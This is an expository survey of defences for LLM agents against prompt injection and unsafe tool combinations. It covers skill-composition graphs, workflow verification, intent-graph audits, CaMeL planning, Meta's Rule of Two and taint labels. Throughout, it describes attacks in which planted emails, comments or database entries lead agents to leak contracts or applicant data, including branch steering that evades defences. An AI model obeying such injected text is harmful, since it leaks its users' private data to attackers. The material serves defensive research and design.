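Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects from GitHub. It reported risks in 238 of them, or 4.4%. In 129 projects the sensitive tool could send data outside, in 74 it had access to files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code, with some projects in more than one group. The median project took 14 seconds to analyse, and 95% took less than three minutes. At that speed, a developer could repeat the search after every code change.

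To check the reports, two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of them and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed, but they considered the tool at the end of it harmless. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators with restricted functions. The researchers judged each tool by the damage it could do directly, so they would also have dismissed `read_contracts`, which only reads files but supplies the document in the office leak. Some of the tools in the rejected reports could be half of a dangerous combination if the same agent can also send data out.

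The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but had not triggered a report, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed, mainly because developers had written their own wrappers around commands and tools or because programs attached tools while running. The share of all risks that AgentFlow misses also depends on how many such agents are in the whole collection. If there are thousands, the missed risks could outnumber the reported ones.

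### Building a graph of public skills

Skills from public marketplaces pose a different problem, because each has its own author and nobody has written a program that combines them. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, built KnotScryer, a program that searches for dangerous combinations of such skills. They applied it to 13,598 skills that the marketplace ClawHub had reviewed and labelled clean. Those skills form about 92 million pairs, far too many to test by running an agent with each pair.

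Their attacker can only plant text where a skill will read it, and can't publish a skill, change the user's request or alter the agent's software. In one of their examples, an agent has one skill that inspects projects on the code-hosting site GitLab and another that installs and runs projects. Instructions in a public GitLab comment thread led the agent to run a project of the attacker's choice.

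Their main case study is a pair of skills that resembles the office agent. `outlook-plus` reads a user's Outlook inbox, and `cold-email-engine` sends email to any address. Li and colleagues describe the final attack on this pair but don't print KnotScryer's intermediate records, so the entries below come from applying their definitions to what the two skills do.

KnotScryer first summarizes each skill's capabilities from the skill's description and scripts. The summary covers the skill's inputs and outputs, main operations, and side effects, as well as where its data becomes visible and which trust boundaries the data crosses. For each claim in the summary, KnotScryer also records the supporting file and passage, the extraction method, and a confidence score.

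| Part of the summary | `outlook-plus` | `cold-email-engine` |
|---|---|---|
| Main operation | Read the inbox | Send an email |
| Relevant data | Output: the text of emails, which is private and partly written by outsiders | Input: a recipient and a message |
| Where the data is visible | To the agent | To the recipient |
| Side effect | None needed for the leak | Sends data over the network without separate authorisation |

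The program then looks for edges between skills. Li and colleagues call the passing of data from one skill to the next by the agent a handoff. For an output o of one skill and an input i of another, KnotScryer draws an edge only if four conditions hold:

Edge(o, i) ⇔ Compatible(o, i) ∧ Observable(o) ∧ Controllable(i) ∧ Evidenced(o, i)

| Condition | Meaning | The email pair |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The input accepts the output's type of data, or a table allows the conversion, as when a web address serves as text | The emails and the new message are both text |
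| Observable | The agent can see the output | The skill returns the emails to the agent |
| Controllable | The agent can supply the input | The agent writes the message and chooses the recipient |
| Evidenced | The summaries contain evidence that the output is visible and that the agent can supply the input | The skills' files describe reading and sending email |

The middle two conditions remove many edges that a cautious analyst would otherwise draw. One skill in the collection, `agent-audit-scanner`, writes its results to a local log that other skills' agents don't see, so its output isn't observable. Another, `antigravity-balance`, needs a login token that the agent can't provide, so its input isn't controllable. Comparing only inputs and outputs of compatible types keeps the work manageable. KnotScryer also limits the number of edges from each output, giving priority to those that lead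 to dangerous operations.

### Searching for a violation

An edge shows that data can pass between two skills, which is usually harmless. To find the harmful cases, KnotScryer applies four policies, each with a source, a forbidden destination and a list of safeguards that end the search along a path.

| Policy | Source | Forbidden destination | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Private or secret data, or data derived from it | An outside recipient, without authorisation | Removing the sensitive parts, declassifying the data, or explicit authorisation |
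| Indirect prompt injection | Untrusted content from the internet or third parties | The agent's context or the execution of a task | Cleaning the content or isolating it |
| Code execution | Code or commands | A command line or the execution of a task | Explicit authorisation |
| Fact poisoning | Manipulative content | Memory, configuration or other lasting storage | Cleaning the content, or authorisation to write |

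Each policy is a small state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to fixed rules. The search updates the policy's state as it moves along a path. The data-exfiltration policy would treat the email pair as follows.

| Point on the path | State |
|---|---|
| Before any private data appears | Initial |
| Emails leave `outlook-plus` through an output marked private | Tracking |
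| Their text reaches the message input of `cold-email-engine` | Propagation |
| `cold-email-engine` sends the message without authorisation | Violation |

If `cold-email-engine` required the user's approval, the last state would be Safe and the search would stop following that path. The same happens if a skill removes the sensitive parts of the data or if the data never leaves a skill's private storage. The search also records which skill the data came from, so it keeps two paths that meet at the same sending skill as separate findings. This is useful because they may need different fixes.

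KnotScryer follows one path at a time, so it doesn't test for joint requirements the way Spera's hyperedges do. This doesn't matter for the email pair, because the inbox supplies both the private data and the attacker's text. With the office tools, however, the data-exfiltration policy would report the path from `read_contracts` to `send_email` even if the agent never reads anything from outsiders.

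The search stops at a maximum path length and a maximum number of findings for each policy. Because of these limits and the limit on edges, KnotScryer may miss a dangerous combination even when its summaries are correct. A closure calculation has no such limits and is exhaustive for the graph it receives. Li and colleagues accept that they can't measure how many dangerous chains they miss, and don't claim to find them all.

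### Checking the chain

Each path that ends in a violation goes through two further checks. In the first, KnotScryer attaches an artificial marker to the data at the source and replays the marker's movement along the recorded path. If a safeguard stops the marker before the forbidden operation, KnotScryer drops the finding. For the email pair, the marker would move from the inbox text to the new message and out over the network. The replay uses the graph and doesn't run the skills, so it can detect a broken path but not a mistake in the capability summaries.

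A language model then checks the whole chain, using a fixed prompt. It assesses whether the agent could interpret the first skill's output, whether a plausible task would lead the agent to use the next skill, and whether all the steps could belong to the same task. Dealing with the morning's email is a plausible task that involves both reading and sending, so the model should confirm the email pair as a finding. The model can confirm or downgrade a finding, but it can't add a path that the search didn't find. A mistake at this stage may therefore hide a real danger or let a false alarm through.

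Li and colleagues tested the pair on an agent built with the Hermes framework and the language model GLM-5.1. The inbox contained two emails. One was from a chief financial officer and listed the values of three audit contracts and the names of vendors. The other was a phishing email from the attacker, who posed as a business partner. The user asked the agent to check the email and handle whatever needed handling. The agent followed the attacker's instructions and sent the attacker the contract values and vendor names. When the researchers uninstalled `cold-email-engine` and repeated the test, the agent didn't send the data.

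This shows that the path KnotScryer looks for can lead to a real leak, at least with this model. But the attacker had an advantage because he knew which skills the user had installed and asked for the sending skill by name. Li and colleagues also attacked all 612 chains that KnotScryer reported, with an average success rate of 79.2%. Those tests started the first skill with a generic instruction instead of an everyday request.

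### Acting on a finding

The simplest response to a finding is to keep the two skills apart. Li and colleagues suggest advising users not to install both, or hiding one from the agent while the other is available. A user who needs both could give `outlook-plus` to one agent and `cold-email-engine` to another, but this works only if the agents can't exchange results.

An operator can also remove or restrict a tool. The purchasing manager's company could replace `send_email` with a tool that only saves drafts, which she would then send herself. This closes the route to outsiders no matter what the agent has read, but adds a little time to every message. Removing `read_contracts` instead would protect the contracts but leave the private mail in her inbox exposed.

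An approval step interrupts the path between tools without removing any of them. The operator can use the finding to decide where to require approval, so that the manager confirms outgoing messages but not every search of her calendar. She could refuse to send the stranger the Northgate contract and still approve the same call later if she has asked for it herself.

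## The case for limiting the agent to audited plans and tool sets

An agent that may call four tools in any order can produce about 1.4 million different sequences of up to ten calls, while a program that makes four calls in a fixed order produces one. Supporters of limiting the agent would therefore restrict what it can do until an audit can cover all of it.

If the office agent can only follow a plan that never opens a contract, the stranger's email can't add that step, however persuasive it is. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) supports the general idea, warning that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there, so security teams must also keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

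A developer can set those bounds by fixing the agent's steps in advance, or by letting the agent choose their order while making sure it never has a dangerous combination of tools.

### Checking a fixed workflow

Several frameworks let developers write an agent as a workflow, a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the permitted moves between them. The language model can still write text or choose between branches, but it can't make a move that has no edge in the graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from code written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK. The program labels each node by kind, such as a tool call, a model call, a router that picks the next branch, or a human approval.

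Suppose the purchasing manager's company pays invoices with such a workflow and requires approval before every payment. A router sends large invoices to the manager and then to `pay_invoice`, but a developer has let small ones go straight to `pay_invoice`. Agentproof removes every human node from a copy of the graph and searches forward from the start. If the search still reaches `pay_invoice`, some route avoids approval, and the program prints that route as evidence. The search processes each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the number of nodes plus edges, |V| + |E|.

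Other checks test for steps with no way forward, exits that no route reaches, and loops with no way out. Agentproof has a small language, with seven forms, for writing rules about the order of events.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `G !a` | a never happens |
| `a -> F b` | After a, b happens before a happens again |
| `a U b` | Every step is a until b happens |
| `a -> F[<=k] b` | b happens within k steps of a |
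| `a -> F b -> F c` | After a, first b and then c happen before a happens again |
| `(rule) AND (rule)` | Both rules hold |
| `(rule) OR (rule)` | At least one of the rules holds |

Agentproof turns each rule into a state machine. The machine for `a -> F b` has three states: idle, waiting for b, and violated. Agentproof then searches pairs (v, q), where v is a node of the workflow and q is a state of the rule. It starts at the entry node with the rule idle, follows every edge, and updates the rule's state with the event at each node. If the search reaches a pair in which q is the violated state, the route to that pair breaks the rule. A workflow with a loop can have infinitely many routes, but the search always ends because the number of pairs is finite. For example, a 12-node workflow and a three-state rule have at most 36 pairs.

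None of the seven forms can refer to earlier steps, which is why "no payment before approval" needs the check on human nodes. This gap affects one of Xavier and colleagues' own rules, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, which is meant to require approval for software releases. A workflow that releases the software first and gets approval afterwards satisfies it. Under their definition of the state machine, a workflow that releases once and never gets approval would also pass, because only a second release triggers the violation. However, they report catching a missing review after a drafted email, so the program may be stricter than the definition.

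Agentproof's developers tested it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included. Five had structural defects. In one, replies to normal-priority emails reached a drafting step that had no edge to the sending step. In another, a group of brainstorming agents took turns forever. Ten workflows had no human approval step, although some of these were low-risk and arguably didn't need one. The results show that the program finds the kinds of defect it looks for, but not how common those defects are in real workflows. The program is fast enough, since the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

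The program recognises human steps less reliably. In LangGraph workflows, it looks for the word "human" in the node's name. It would mistake an approval step called `manager_signoff` for a model call and raise a false alarm. It would presumably count a model call named `humanise_reply` as an approval, which is worse because it hides the fact that an approval is missing.

Agentproof would be of little use for the office agent in its current form. The graph of the agent's loop runs from the model to each tool and back, so it allows calls in any order. To benefit from Agentproof, the company would have to replace the loop with a fixed workflow.

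### A plan for each task

A fixed workflow suits invoices, but the manager's requests change from day to day. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) instead uses a new graph for each task. Before the agent reads anything, a language model takes the user's request and the list of available tools and writes an intent graph with five parts, G = (V, E, Λ, Π, R). For a request to answer the overnight mail and arrange any meetings, the graph might look like this.

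| Part | Meaning | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| V | The goals | Read the mail, find free times, reply |
| E | Preconditions, meaning which goals must come before others | Reading comes before replying |
| Λ | The tools allowed for each goal | `read_inbox`, `calendar` and `send_email` respectively |
| Π | A scope test on the inputs of each call | Only messages since yesterday; any recipient, because the request names none |
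| R | Whether the agent may repeat the goal | It may send several replies |

Ordinary code then compares each call with the graph, which takes a few millionths of a second. It blocks a call if no goal allows the tool or if the preconditions are unmet, and flags a call that fails its scope test. It would block the office agent's attempt to open the Northgate contract, because no goal allows `read_contracts`.

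Blocked and flagged calls go to a second language model, which Shavit calls the guardian. It receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the call under review, and can run short calculations, such as checking whether a recipient's name appears in the request. It never receives the results of tool calls, so an instruction hidden in an email can reach it only if the agent copies the text into a call. The guardian can let the call through or keep it flagged. If an error occurs, the call stays flagged.

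Shavit tested the method on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted prompt injections. He replayed recorded runs on 76 of the tasks and counted an attack as stopped if the code would have blocked or flagged its first harmful step. The table shows the results without the guardian.

| Restriction | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks with a blocked or flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
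|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Allowed tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools and scope tests | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowed tools, scope tests and preconditions | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Allowed tools and scope tests, with lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Preconditions stop few further attacks and nearly double the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call, often because the agent does legitimate steps in a different order from the plan. With all three restrictions, the guardian released 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks with a problem from 40.8% to 34.2% in the set of plans on which Shavit tested it. Each decision took about 3.6 seconds.

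The last row of the table exempts tools that only look up the user's own data, on the theory that an attack does its damage when the agent writes or sends something. This exemption doesn't reduce security in AgentDojo, but it would allow the office leak. `read_contracts` would be exempt because it is a lookup. `send_email` is in the plan, and the scope test accepts any recipient, so nothing would stop the agent from sending the contract to the stranger.

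Shavit's figures come from an agent running on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and he assumes that a blocked agent doesn't find another route. He also tested GPT-5.2 live, but it never followed the injection in 20 undefended runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent. A simpler defence built into AgentDojo also performs well. It has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts and withholds the rest. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs, and the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks, compared with 67.1% when undefended.

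### Planning before reading the data

Shavit's audit leaves the agent's own loop unchanged, so injected text can still influence which calls the agent attempts. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps that text away from the model that chooses the calls. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a name or a date. An interpreter runs the program and stores those values without showing them to the privileged model.

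If the manager asks for a reply to whoever wants a meeting, the program might be:

```
mail = read_inbox(since="yesterday")
sender = quarantined_model("Who is asking for a meeting?", mail)
slot = calendar("Thursday")
send_email(to=sender, body="Could we meet on Thursday at " + slot + "?")
```

The stranger's line about the contract reaches only the quarantined model. That model's output can't add a call to `read_contracts`, so this program can't leak the contract.

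The stranger can still influence the values. Suppose the manager asks the agent to send the contract to Northgate's lawyer, whose address is somewhere in her mail. The program now includes the contract, and a forged email could supply the wrong address. To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this protection mathematically. Its theorem guarantees that changes to untrusted data can't alter a value that has passed a test for being trusted. In the paper's email example, the policy tests the subject and the body but accepts an address extracted from an untrusted message, so the guarantee covers the email's contents but not its recipient.

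An auditor can check the whole plan before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates CaMeL's program into a state machine and uses a model checker to test it against rules about order and trust. If the plan can break a rule, the checker returns a sequence of steps that does so, and the privileged model uses that sequence to rewrite the plan. Injections in tool results cannot affect this rewrite, because no tool has run yet. *CaMeLoT* could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. Most of the others depend on facts available only at run time, such as who has access to a shared file.

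One of their example rules forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address comes from untrusted text. Applied to email, this rule would stop the agent from sending the contract to a forged address. It would also reject the four-line program above, because the agent has to take the stranger's address from his email to answer him, as it would with any new correspondent.

Another rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The model checker tests whether the plan calls `request_ir_approval` first, and the paper's example of a safe plan ignores the answer and then disconnects the computer. The check therefore shows that the agent asks for approval, but not that anyone gave it, unless the approval tool itself halts the program after a refusal.

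An earlier paper, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), proposes writing plans in a smaller language than Python to make them easier to verify. It also suggests matching the strictness of checks to each operation's risk, so that they disrupt routine work less.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With or without their extension, another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and policies blocked 17. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a rival system and reports that it completed 59 tasks, while CaMeL completed only 29. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may have lowered its score. CaMeL was the safest system in that comparison, with no successful attack in 629 attempts.

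Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL directly with undefended agents, testing five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional work to four specialists. Using CaMeL for each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the loss came from planning ahead, not from blocked calls. The loss would have been larger if they hadn't added descriptions of the format of every tool's results. CaMeL's planner needs these descriptions because it writes the plan before seeing any results, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and adjust.

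### Removing the combination

An operator who wants to keep the agent's loop can instead remove one tool from every minimal unsafe set. If the graph is complete, the agent can then safely call the remaining tools in any order, because every unsafe collection of tools contains a minimal unsafe set.

If the analyst ignores the private data in the inbox, the office agent has one minimal unsafe set, so there are three ways to make it safe.

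| Tool removed | Work the agent can still do | Work it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Send contracts and book meetings at the manager's request | Sort or answer her mail |
| `read_contracts` | Answer mail and arrange meetings | Check, quote or attach a contract |
| `send_email` | Read mail and contracts, and prepare summaries | Reply to anyone |

If `calendar` can invite outsiders, there is a second minimal unsafe set, with `calendar` in place of `send_email`. The company would then have to both remove `send_email` and stop the agent from inviting outsiders. Alternatively, it could remove one of the two reading tools, since each belongs to both sets.

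Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule that developers can apply without drawing a graph. During one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check, unless it can start a new session with an empty context.

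Meta's example is an email assistant much like the office agent. To limit it to [B] and [C], the developer lets it read mail only from trusted senders. To limit it to [A] and [C], the developer gives it no real data, perhaps by running it in a test environment. To limit it to [A] and [B], a person must check any message to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. The last option would suit the purchasing manager, because the agent could write to her colleagues freely and she would approve replies to strangers.

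The Rule of Two addresses the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and Meta warns that an agent can satisfy it and still make mistakes or have excessive privileges. Some pairs of capabilities are also dangerous, such as the one in Invariant Labs' destructive flow. An agent that reads strangers' invitations and controls the manager's calendar could cancel all her appointments. The rule would permit this agent unless its developer classed the calendar as a sensitive system.

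Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta and a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser. Under Chromium's rule, programmers must not combine untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges in the same piece of code. Keeping dangerous powers apart is a much older principle than either. Under separation of duty, a standard control in accounting, a clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it, so a fraud requires two people.

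David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a more flexible version in 1989, the Chinese Wall model, for firms that advise competing clients. A consultant's permissions depend on what she has already read, so she may start with any bank's files but may not then open a rival's. Meta allows a similar one-way switch within a session, in which an agent first browses the internet and then loses its ability to communicate externally when it turns to internal systems. An office agent that lost `send_email` on opening a contract could still answer the mail first, but it couldn't then send the contract even to Northgate's real lawyer.

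### When the task depends on what the agent finds

The main objection to all these limits is that a good assistant deals with things nobody foresaw. One of the overnight emails might come from a real supplier who needs a copy of an old invoice. The manager would want the agent to find it, but nobody could have planned that step before reading the email. In Shavit's tests, at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The problem is worst when the untrusted text specifies the work, for example if the manager tells the agent to do whatever a supplier asks in an email.

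Supporters reply that most tasks are more predictable than they look, and that a restricted agent can handle the exceptions by revising the plan, preparing for several outcomes, asking a person, or passing part of the work to another agent. Each of these methods can give the attacker another chance to influence what the agent does.

The obvious way to replan is to show the planner what the agent has found and let it write new steps. The model that chooses the tool calls then reads the stranger's text, as in an ordinary agent. Two systems try to avoid this. Fides asks the planner for one step at a time but hides the content of tool results from it. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes DRIFT as deriving constraints from the trusted request, freezing them, and checking every later action against them, so the agent can change its steps within those limits. But frozen constraints that didn't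 allow for the supplier's request would still block the invoice, and constraints loose enough to allow anything requested in an email would allow the contract too.

A planner can also prepare for different outcomes without seeing any of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where almost every step depends on what appears. The planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it can anticipate, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran.

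The results give some support to the claim that such tasks are predictable. Without the restriction, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 automatically scored tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. With a branching plan and Claude reading the screen, it solved 62 of these (57%) in at least one of five attempts. On a single attempt it solved 31 (28%). The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, since a user can't always tell which of five attempts has worked. In a related test, Fides did about as well as the branching plans, but its token overhead was 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for the branching plans, because it consulted the planner at every step.

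An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan, but can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes clicking on cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to check the agent's reading of the screen, and found attacks that evaded each defence. The office agent would have the same weakness if its plan attached the contract whenever the sender was Northgate's lawyer. The stranger would only need to get the quarantined model to identify him as the lawyer.

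Human approval handles surprises better than any prepared branch. The manager can see that the supplier's request for an invoice is reasonable and the stranger's request for a contract is not. But approval protects her only if she reads what she approves, and Meta cites a user blindly confirming a warning as an example of how its rule can fail. Shavit's strictest audit would interrupt her during two in five harmless tasks, which could teach her to approve requests without reading them. His guardian could take over some of the decisions. But because it can't see tool results, it can't tell whether an address came from the manager's contacts or the stranger's email, and showing it the email would expose it to the injection.

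Even if the work is split so that every tool stays in use and no single agent has a dangerous set, one agent can still pass information to another through a shared file. Brewer and Nash found this weakness earlier among consultants. A consultant who has read one bank's files could copy what she learned into an oil company's file, where a colleague who advises a rival bank could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore added a second rule that restricts where a consultant can write.

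Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate a similar failure with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator requests information about job applicants from a database agent, summarises it, and instructs a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent follow their original plans, but the coordinator includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The notification agent's planner reads the planted instruction in the summary and adds a call that emails the data to the attacker.

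They also prove that if a system has at least two agents, the agents can pass results to one another, and one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data, then some user request will let that data change the sequence of calls. Protecting each agent separately doesn't prevent this.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into trusted instructions, which the receiving planner can read, and values from tools, which it can't see. The interpreter rejects any request that mixes tool results into the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 36.1% of runs without CaMeL, 0.5% with each agent protected separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without protection, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might. On AssetOpsBench, the extra rule lowered the share of tasks completed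 by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Multi-CaMeL stops the planted text from adding calls, but the text can still affect which branches of their plans the agents take and change the values they pass on. The tests ran without the data policies that would check those values. If the mail agent passes the stranger's address to a second agent whose plan is to send the contract, the contract still leaves the company even though both agents follow their plans.

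## The case for judging each action by what came before it

An agent following an audited plan can still send a contract to the wrong person, because the address that makes the call harmful may not be known until the agent reads its messages. Supporters of run-time checking therefore conclude that the best time to judge a call is just before the agent makes it. By then, the software can have a record of which files the agent has opened, who wrote the messages it has read and which recipient it has chosen, all of which an analyst working a week earlier would have to guess.

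On this view, the purchasing manager can keep all four tools, and the agent can choose its own steps. The agent could answer strangers, open contracts and look up an old invoice that nobody had planned for. The software would intervene only when the agent's earlier actions make its next call dangerous.

A check that tracks the trajectory can also handle cases that closure can't, such as small refunds that together exceed a limit, or a deletion that is harmless only while a backup exists.

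### Taint labels

The best-developed method uses taint labels, marks on data that record where it came from or how secret it is, and that travel with it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built them into Fides, Microsoft's experimental agent. Each label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the labels combine as follows:

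(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (trusted only if both are trusted, R₁ ∩ R₂)

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

A language model can copy any part of its prompt into its output, so the simplest version gives the whole conversation a single label. Each new tool result updates that label, and every call the model requests inherits it. Before executing a call, the software applies one or both of these rules:

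- **Trusted action:** a call with serious consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its inputs are trusted.
- **Permitted readers:** a call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

In the office example, suppose the agent opens only the stranger's message, the company treats free times as public, and only the purchasing department may read the contract. Costa and colleagues treat the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers. The last two columns show whether each rule would allow an email to the stranger at that point.

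| Latest event | Conversation label | Trusted action | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Trusted; anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| `read_inbox` returns the stranger's message | Untrusted; manager and stranger | Refused | Allowed |
| `calendar` returns a free hour | Untrusted; manager and stranger | Refused | Allowed |
| `read_contracts` returns the contract | Untrusted; manager | Refused | Refused |

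Under the permitted-readers rule, the agent can propose a meeting to the stranger before it opens the contract, but can't write to him afterwards.

The trusted-action rule is stricter here, but it can separate the two identical calls that no check on a single call could tell apart. When the manager herself asks the agent to send the contract to Northgate's lawyer and types his address, the agent has read nothing untrusted, provided the company trusts its own contract folder. The rule therefore allows that call, but it refuses the same call after the stranger's message. Costa and colleagues note that a company could use this rule alone, assuming that any disclosure ordered in a trusted conversation is intentional. If the company enforces both rules, someone must first add the lawyer to the contract's list of readers.

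### When labels spread too far

One objection is that labels spread until the agent can do nothing useful. In the original example, the agent reads twelve messages, and the manager may be the only person allowed to read all of them. The permitted-readers rule would then let the agent write only to the manager. Under the trusted-action rule, one message from a stranger would block every later email.

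Fides reduces the problem by hiding data from the model. If a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also put questions to a quarantined model, as in CaMeL, and limit the form of the answer. A request for a meeting might go as follows:

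1. The agent calls `read_inbox`, and Fides puts the text of each message into a variable.
2. The agent asks the quarantined model whether any message requests a meeting, and accepts only yes or no.
3. The agent reads the answer, which is yes, and calls `calendar`.
4. The agent calls `send_email` with a free time, using a variable that holds the sender's address.

The answer is untrusted, but it can carry only one bit. Fides includes the type of data in the label, so a rule can accept an untrusted yes or no and still reject untrusted free text. The stranger might get a meeting by making the quarantined model answer wrongly, but he can't use that answer to ask for a contract. The company would also need to accept his address as a recipient. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate sender addresses, which could justify labelling those addresses as trusted.

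The model in Fides still can't follow an unforeseen request in an email without exposing itself to the text.

The protection covers direct movement of data, but not everything an outsider could infer from the agent's choices. If the manager tells the agent to accept the meeting only if the contract has more than a year to run, the stranger learns something about the contract from the acceptance. Preventing this would mean blocking nearly every call visible to outsiders after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

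The Fides paper reports that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent with no rules, and none succeeded when Fides enforced its rules. Hiding data without enforcing the rules still let 21 through. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
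| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovers much of the lost work except on travel tasks, where the rules rarely interfered and GPT-4o often misused the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised Fides from 41% to 68% on travel. Some failures would remain with any model, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent.

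The figure of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's own attacks used it. The result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data won't know which fields future attacks will use. AgentDojo's automatic scoring also counted three successful attacks against Fides, which the researchers dismissed after inspecting them.

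### Tracing what influenced a call

Another way to limit the spread is to work out which earlier events influenced a call and ignore the rest. AgentArmor, a system from ByteDance (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), does this with a graph. It treats the trajectory like a computer program and applies methods that programmers use to find bugs.

AgentArmor extends the graph as the agent works and checks it before each tool call. The nodes include prompts, the model's stated reasoning, tool names, tool inputs and results. Some edges record control dependencies, where something influenced the decision to act, and others record data dependencies, where a value passed from one place to another. These definitions give the following edges for the last two calls of the office leak.

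| From | To | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's message | The decision to call `read_contracts` | Control |
| The stranger's message | The decision to call `send_email` | Control |
| The stranger's message | The recipient's address | Data |
| The contract | The attachment | Data |

A registry supplies labels for known tools and data, and a language model labels unfamiliar ones. The software then carries the labels along the edges. A node with several incoming edges takes the highest secrecy and the lowest trust of its sources. Programmers call this type checking, because it resembles how a compiler checks that a program never uses text where it needs a number. Here, the check would find an untrusted message controlling a sensitive action and a secret document going to an outsider, and would block the email.

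This graph has edges only for what actually happened, while a flow graph drawn before deployment has an edge for everything that could happen. Suppose the manager had also asked the agent to email a reminder to a colleague. No edge would lead from the stranger's message to the reminder, so AgentArmor could allow the reminder even after the agent had read the message. The single conversation label would block it under the trusted-action rule.

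The weakness is that the trajectory doesn't show why a model chose a call. AgentArmor uses a second language model to infer the dependencies, and Wang and colleagues report that it confuses control dependencies with data dependencies. If the manager says to propose Thursday to anyone who wants a meeting, her instruction controls the reply and the email only supplies data. AgentArmor raises a false alarm if the second model records the email as the controlling influence, and may miss an attack if that model overlooks a real influence. The second model may also double the running time.

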